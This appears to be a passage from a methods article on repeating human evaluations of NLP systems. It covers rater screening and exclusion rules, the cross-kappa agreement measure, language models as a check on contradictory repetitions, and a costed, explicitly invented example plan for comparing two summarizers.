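Five of the eight repetitions kept the complete order of the systems, but some of these successes are weak evidence. Two systems would keep their order by chance half the time, three systems one time in six, and four systems one time in 24.

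The study of scientific definitions had only two raters and the worst result. In the original, at least one rater found an error in 38%, 52% and 86% of the definitions from the three systems. In the repetition, the figure was 78% for all three, so the 48-point gap between the highest and lowest rates disappeared.

Across the 26 experiments that ReproNLP repeated between 2023 and 2025, those with more raters tended to have a lower CV*. It was below 23 in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters. The other had a CV* of 85, despite using more than 130 raters in every run. It asked people to count contradicted facts, which is harder than choosing the better of two texts. Three experiments with only three raters each had values between 2.8 and 9.9. Because the experiments differ in task as well as number of raters, the pattern doesn't show how much extra raters helped.

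Comparisons between texts also did better than direct scores, with an average CV* of 16 against 23. Part of this advantage may come from the measure. In the paraphrase study, the four systems' scores always add up to about zero, so a stricter panel cannot lower them all.

### Two repetitions that could not use the original raters

In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated Reif and colleagues' 2022 study of style changes, which tested systems that rewrite a sentence to make it more positive. Six professional raters scored from 0 to 100 how well each rewrite kept the rest of the meaning. They first practiced on ten examples and could ask the researchers questions.

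Onderková's team could not hire these people, so it recruited six workers on Prolific with approval rates of at least 99%. There was no practice session. The workers judged the same 50 sentences, with three people for each:

| Source of the rewrite | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Language model told only to paraphrase | 90 | 46 |
| Earlier system based on translation | 87 | 73 |
| Language model shown examples of style changes | 86 | 65 |
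| People | 85 | 75 |
| Earlier system trained by reinforcement learning | 85 | 68 |
| Language model without examples | 70 | 50 |

In the repetition, the system that originally ranked first came last, and the human rewrites moved up to first place. Reif and colleagues had concluded that their method, the language model with examples, did about as well as people and the two earlier systems, but this time it scored below all three.

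Krippendorff's alpha in the repetition was 0.10, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.19. Leaving out one rater at a time gave values between 0.04 and 0.19, so no single rater was responsible for the low agreement. The original study reported no coefficient, so it is unknown whether the professionals agreed better.

Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing practice session mattered, because it is not obvious how to judge whether a sentence keeps its meaning when its tone is supposed to change. They also suggest that people have come to expect more of language models since 2021. The professionals may also have been better at the task. The repetition changed both the raters and their training, so it can't separate these explanations.

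Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) had a similar problem in *ReproHum #0927-03*, because they had no access to the Mechanical Turk workers whom the original researchers had used and trusted from earlier studies. They instead recruited 96 people on Prolific, who chose the more fluent of two texts or called them equal. The new raters declared fewer ties than the original ones. Alpha averaged 0.13 over 32 batches of 30 pairs, with three raters per batch.

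The team then took the two batches with the lowest alpha and the two with the highest, and added 17 raters to each:

| Batch | Alpha with 3 raters | Alpha with 20 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Some of this movement was inevitable, because the team had picked the most extreme batches, which were extreme partly by chance. The change in the verdicts is more worrying. With 20 raters, the results shifted for all four systems, and one went from being rated less fluent than its rival to more fluent. When seven of the original 12 raters repeated the task a month later, alpha between their old and new answers was 0.46, so much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent.

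### Mistakes in the original studies

Repeating an evaluation also uncovers errors. Dinkar and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Thomson, Reiter and Belz found major flaws in all six evaluations that ReproHum repeated in its first phase. Onderková's team cites the same study for flaws such as unclear instructions, software bugs and researchers improperly dropping outliers.

Exclusion rules are especially hard to recover. Thomson and Belz examined 20 papers whose authors had already agreed to share materials. None of the six papers that excluded responses recorded how. For most of the others, they could not tell whether anyone had been excluded. A laboratory that repeats such a study can therefore end up with a different panel even if it recruits similar people.

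Repeat evaluations contain mistakes too. Onderková's team lost nine judgments because its form saved them incorrectly, but the loss had little effect on the averages. Dinkar and colleagues give CV* values of 0.09 and 0.08 for two of their comparisons, but the scores in the same table imply about 24 and 22.

### Measuring agreement between two panels

A repetition produces two panels that have judged the same items, so researchers can measure agreement between the panels as well as within each. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, introduced a coefficient for this, which they call cross-kappa:

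cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between panels) / (disagreement between panels expected by chance)

Researchers calculate the observed disagreement by pairing every rater in one panel with every rater in the other and comparing their answers to the same item. They calculate the expected disagreement by pairing answers across all items. Cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa when each panel has one rater and the categories are unordered.

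Cross-kappa is low whenever raters are inconsistent, even if the two panels are alike. A normalized version corrects for this:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa in panel 1 × kappa in panel 2)

A value near 1 means that the panels differ no more from each other than their own members do. Wong and colleagues applied both measures to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur:

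| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For contentment, both panels would count as at least moderately reliable, but their answers were unrelated, perhaps because they understood the word differently. Agreement on awe was poor within both cities' panels, but their answers followed a fairly similar pattern.

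Kappa also depended heavily on the panel. For contemplation, it was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, although the videos, platform and form were the same. Wong and colleagues point out that no interval calculated from one panel would have revealed this variation.

The same calculation can compare screened raters with unscreened ones, or crowd workers with experts. Estimating the kappas requires at least two raters per item in each panel. The normalized version is unstable when either kappa is close to 0, which is common in small evaluations of text.

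### Language models as a check on contradictory repetitions

Sometimes one repetition of an evaluation confirms the original and the other contradicts it. For such cases, *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) proposes having language models do the same task. If several different models agree strongly with each other and with one repetition, and disagree strongly with the other, the paper treats the repetition they agree with as more likely to be right.

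They tested this on three sets of contradictory studies, with 12 combinations of models. In each set, the models' scores mostly agreed with the original study and the repetition that confirmed it. For summaries of meetings, their scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original and close to 0 with the outlying repetition. Huidrom and Belz suspect a coding error in that repetition, because an unusual sample of raters would be unlikely to produce scores unrelated to any of the others.

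These correlations are high largely because the study included one set of summaries by people, which nearly everyone scored much higher than those from the six summarizers. Without the human summaries, the published scores give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57 between the models and the original. The models' scores therefore confirm that the human summaries were better, which the outlying repetition did not show, but they are weak evidence about the order of the summarizers.

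ReproNLP used the method in 2025 for its three contradictory cases. The models' results supported the original order for scientific definitions and for the overall quality of summaries. For style changes, they matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs of systems and the repetition on 9, a difference too small to favour either. Belz and colleagues stress that a repetition whose results differ from the models' may be sound but have an unusual panel.

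The check seems most useful for finding errors such as reversed signs or scores attached to the wrong texts. It is a poor way to settle a dispute about taste, because models can share a preference that many readers lack. When models contradict a panel, the team should first look for a mistake in the data rather than discard the panel.

### A plan for two systems and 100 articles

Most evaluations will never be repeated, but teams can design them so that readers can check how much the screening affected the results. The example here is again the invented study of summarizers A and B, with the same 100 articles and variances as in the earlier calculations.

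The team first has to divide its money between raters and articles. Suppose reading an article and scoring both summaries takes three minutes, and pay is £12.60 an hour, the rate that Onderková's team used:

| Raters | Articles each | Raters per article | Pay | Standard error of B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | £189 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | £63 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | £126 | 0.13 |
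| 30 | 10 | 3 | £189 | 0.11 |

Ten people who each read ten articles give a more precise result than three people who read every article, for a third of the money. But with one rater per article, the team can't calculate agreement, so the plan uses 30 raters. With 30, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 0.32, which is still larger than the 0.2 it measured before.

If the team had more articles, it would do better to spread the same number of scores over them. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicted how panels would label emotions, spreading a fixed number of labels over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14. But *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates that with too few judges, no number of items is enough to reach a chosen level of reliability. Its judges are language models, but the same arithmetic applies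 to people.

Before collecting any scores, the team chooses Krippendorff's alpha with the interval distance to measure agreement. Alpha works when different people score different articles, and the interval distance suits a study that compares averages. The team also commits to using a second coefficient, AC2, and a bootstrap that keeps both summaries of an article together.

It sets no minimum alpha. Thomson and Belz tested their example plan on made-up scores for three systems with true averages of 2, 3 and 4. The systems clearly differed, but alpha was 0.40, below the 0.67 the plan required for even a tentative conclusion.

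**The exclusion rule.** Thomson and Belz recommend writing the rule as a computer script before the study begins and trying it on invented responses. For this study, the rule could be:

1. Admit applicants who answer at least eight of ten test questions correctly on their first attempt.
2. Give each rater four attention checks. Drop all the scores of anyone who misses two or more, and recruit a replacement.
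3. Never drop a rater for reading quickly, for disagreeing with others or for preferring one system.
4. Run the script before calculating any average for A or B, and keep the dropped scores in a separate file.

The second rule has about a 0.2% chance of excluding a careful rater who misses 2% of checks by accident, and a 69% chance of excluding a rater who misses half of them. If the team later thinks of a better rule, it can report the result under that rule as an extra analysis, but the main result still uses the planned rule.

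Suppose 50 people apply to be raters and 30 pass the screening test. Those 30 read ten articles each. The team also draws ten of the 20 who failed and gives them the same task, instructions and pay. Nobody learns their test result until they have finished, since people who know they failed might try less hard. The ten who failed cover 50 of the articles, two people per article, so the team can measure their agreement too.

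Without the test, 60% of the panel would have been people who pass and 40% people who fail. It follows that:

effect of screening on B's lead = 0.4 × (lead among those who passed − lead among those who failed)

The team calculates the gap in brackets from the 50 articles that both groups read, so that differences between articles cancel out. If the people who failed the screening are as consistent as the others, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% margin of error of 0.14; if they are noisier, the margin will be wider. The study could therefore detect that screening had created a lead of 0.2, but not that it had added 0.05.

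This design estimates the effect of excluding people, but not the effect of taking the test, because everyone gets practice from it. To measure both, the team would have to let some randomly chosen applicants skip the test.

### The table to publish

The results might look like this. The scores are invented, but the intervals for B's lead follow from the plan, and nobody fails the attention checks:

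| | With the test | Without the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50 of 50 | |
| Alpha (95% interval) | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.44) | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |
| B's lead (95% interval) | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.47) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

A reader who saw only the first column would learn that B is significantly better and that agreement is fair. The middle column shows the results without the test, with the ten people who failed weighted to count for 40% of the panel. B's lead is no longer significant there. The last column's interval for the change in B's lead includes zero, so the study establishes that the test raised agreement but not that it changed B's lead.

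The team should also report alpha among the raters who failed the screening, and cross-kappa between them and the raters who passed, to help distinguish a shared preference from careless work.

### What it costs, and whether small teams can afford it

At £12.60 an hour, with ten minutes for the test and half an hour for the main task, the raters' pay comes to:

| Work | Pay |
|---|---|
| 50 applicants take the test | £105 |
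| 30 who passed do the task | £189 |
| 10 who failed do the task | £63 |
| Total, before platform fees | £357 |

Of this, £105 goes to people whose scores do not count in the screened result: £42 for the tests of the 20 who failed and £63 for the ten who went on to do the task. If three admitted raters failed the attention checks, replacing them would add about £29, including five more tests. The excluded raters should still be paid, because they did the work and their scores are part of the evidence.

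Checking the screening, which means paying for scores the team considers bad, adds £63 here to a study that would otherwise cost £294, an increase of about a fifth. A team that can't afford this could test 17 applicants and have ten who passed and five who failed read ten articles each. At £130, this costs less than having three people read everything, and it measures B's lead more precisely. But the margin for the effect of screening grows to about 0.21, too wide to rule out that screening created a lead of 0.2, and the design gives no agreement coefficient.

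The objection is stronger when the raters are doctors or professional translators, who cost several times as much and may be hard to find. These figures also leave out the staff time needed to prepare the test, its gold answers and the script. A team facing these constraints can still publish its pass rate, its exclusion rule and B's lead for each rater at almost no cost, but it can't say how its screening affected the result.

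### What the Human Evaluation Datasheet asks

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is the form on which ReproHum laboratories record their experiments. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, recommend filling it in before a study starts, as part of a public registration of the plan, and publishing it with the results. It covers much of what the plan above needs:

| Detail | Does HEDS 3.0 ask for it? |
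|---|---|
| Number of raters whose scores count | Yes |
| Recruitment and training | Yes |
| Registration of the plan in advance | Yes |
| Power analysis | Yes |
| Quality checks and how they worked | Yes |
| Agreement between raters, and of raters with themselves | Yes, the method and the score |
| Methods for effect size and significance | Yes |
| Number of applicants and pass rate | No |
| Number of people excluded | No |
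| Interval for agreement, and number of items behind it | No |
| Results with and without exclusions | No |
| Rate of pay | No, only whether raters received money or something else |

The form is weakest on screening. It has a question on whether failing a check leads to exclusion, and a box for details where a careful team could add the pass rate. But its instructions tell teams to leave anyone they later excluded out of the number of raters. In the example, the form would show 30 raters, and it has no question about the other 20 applicants or the ten of them who also scored the summaries.
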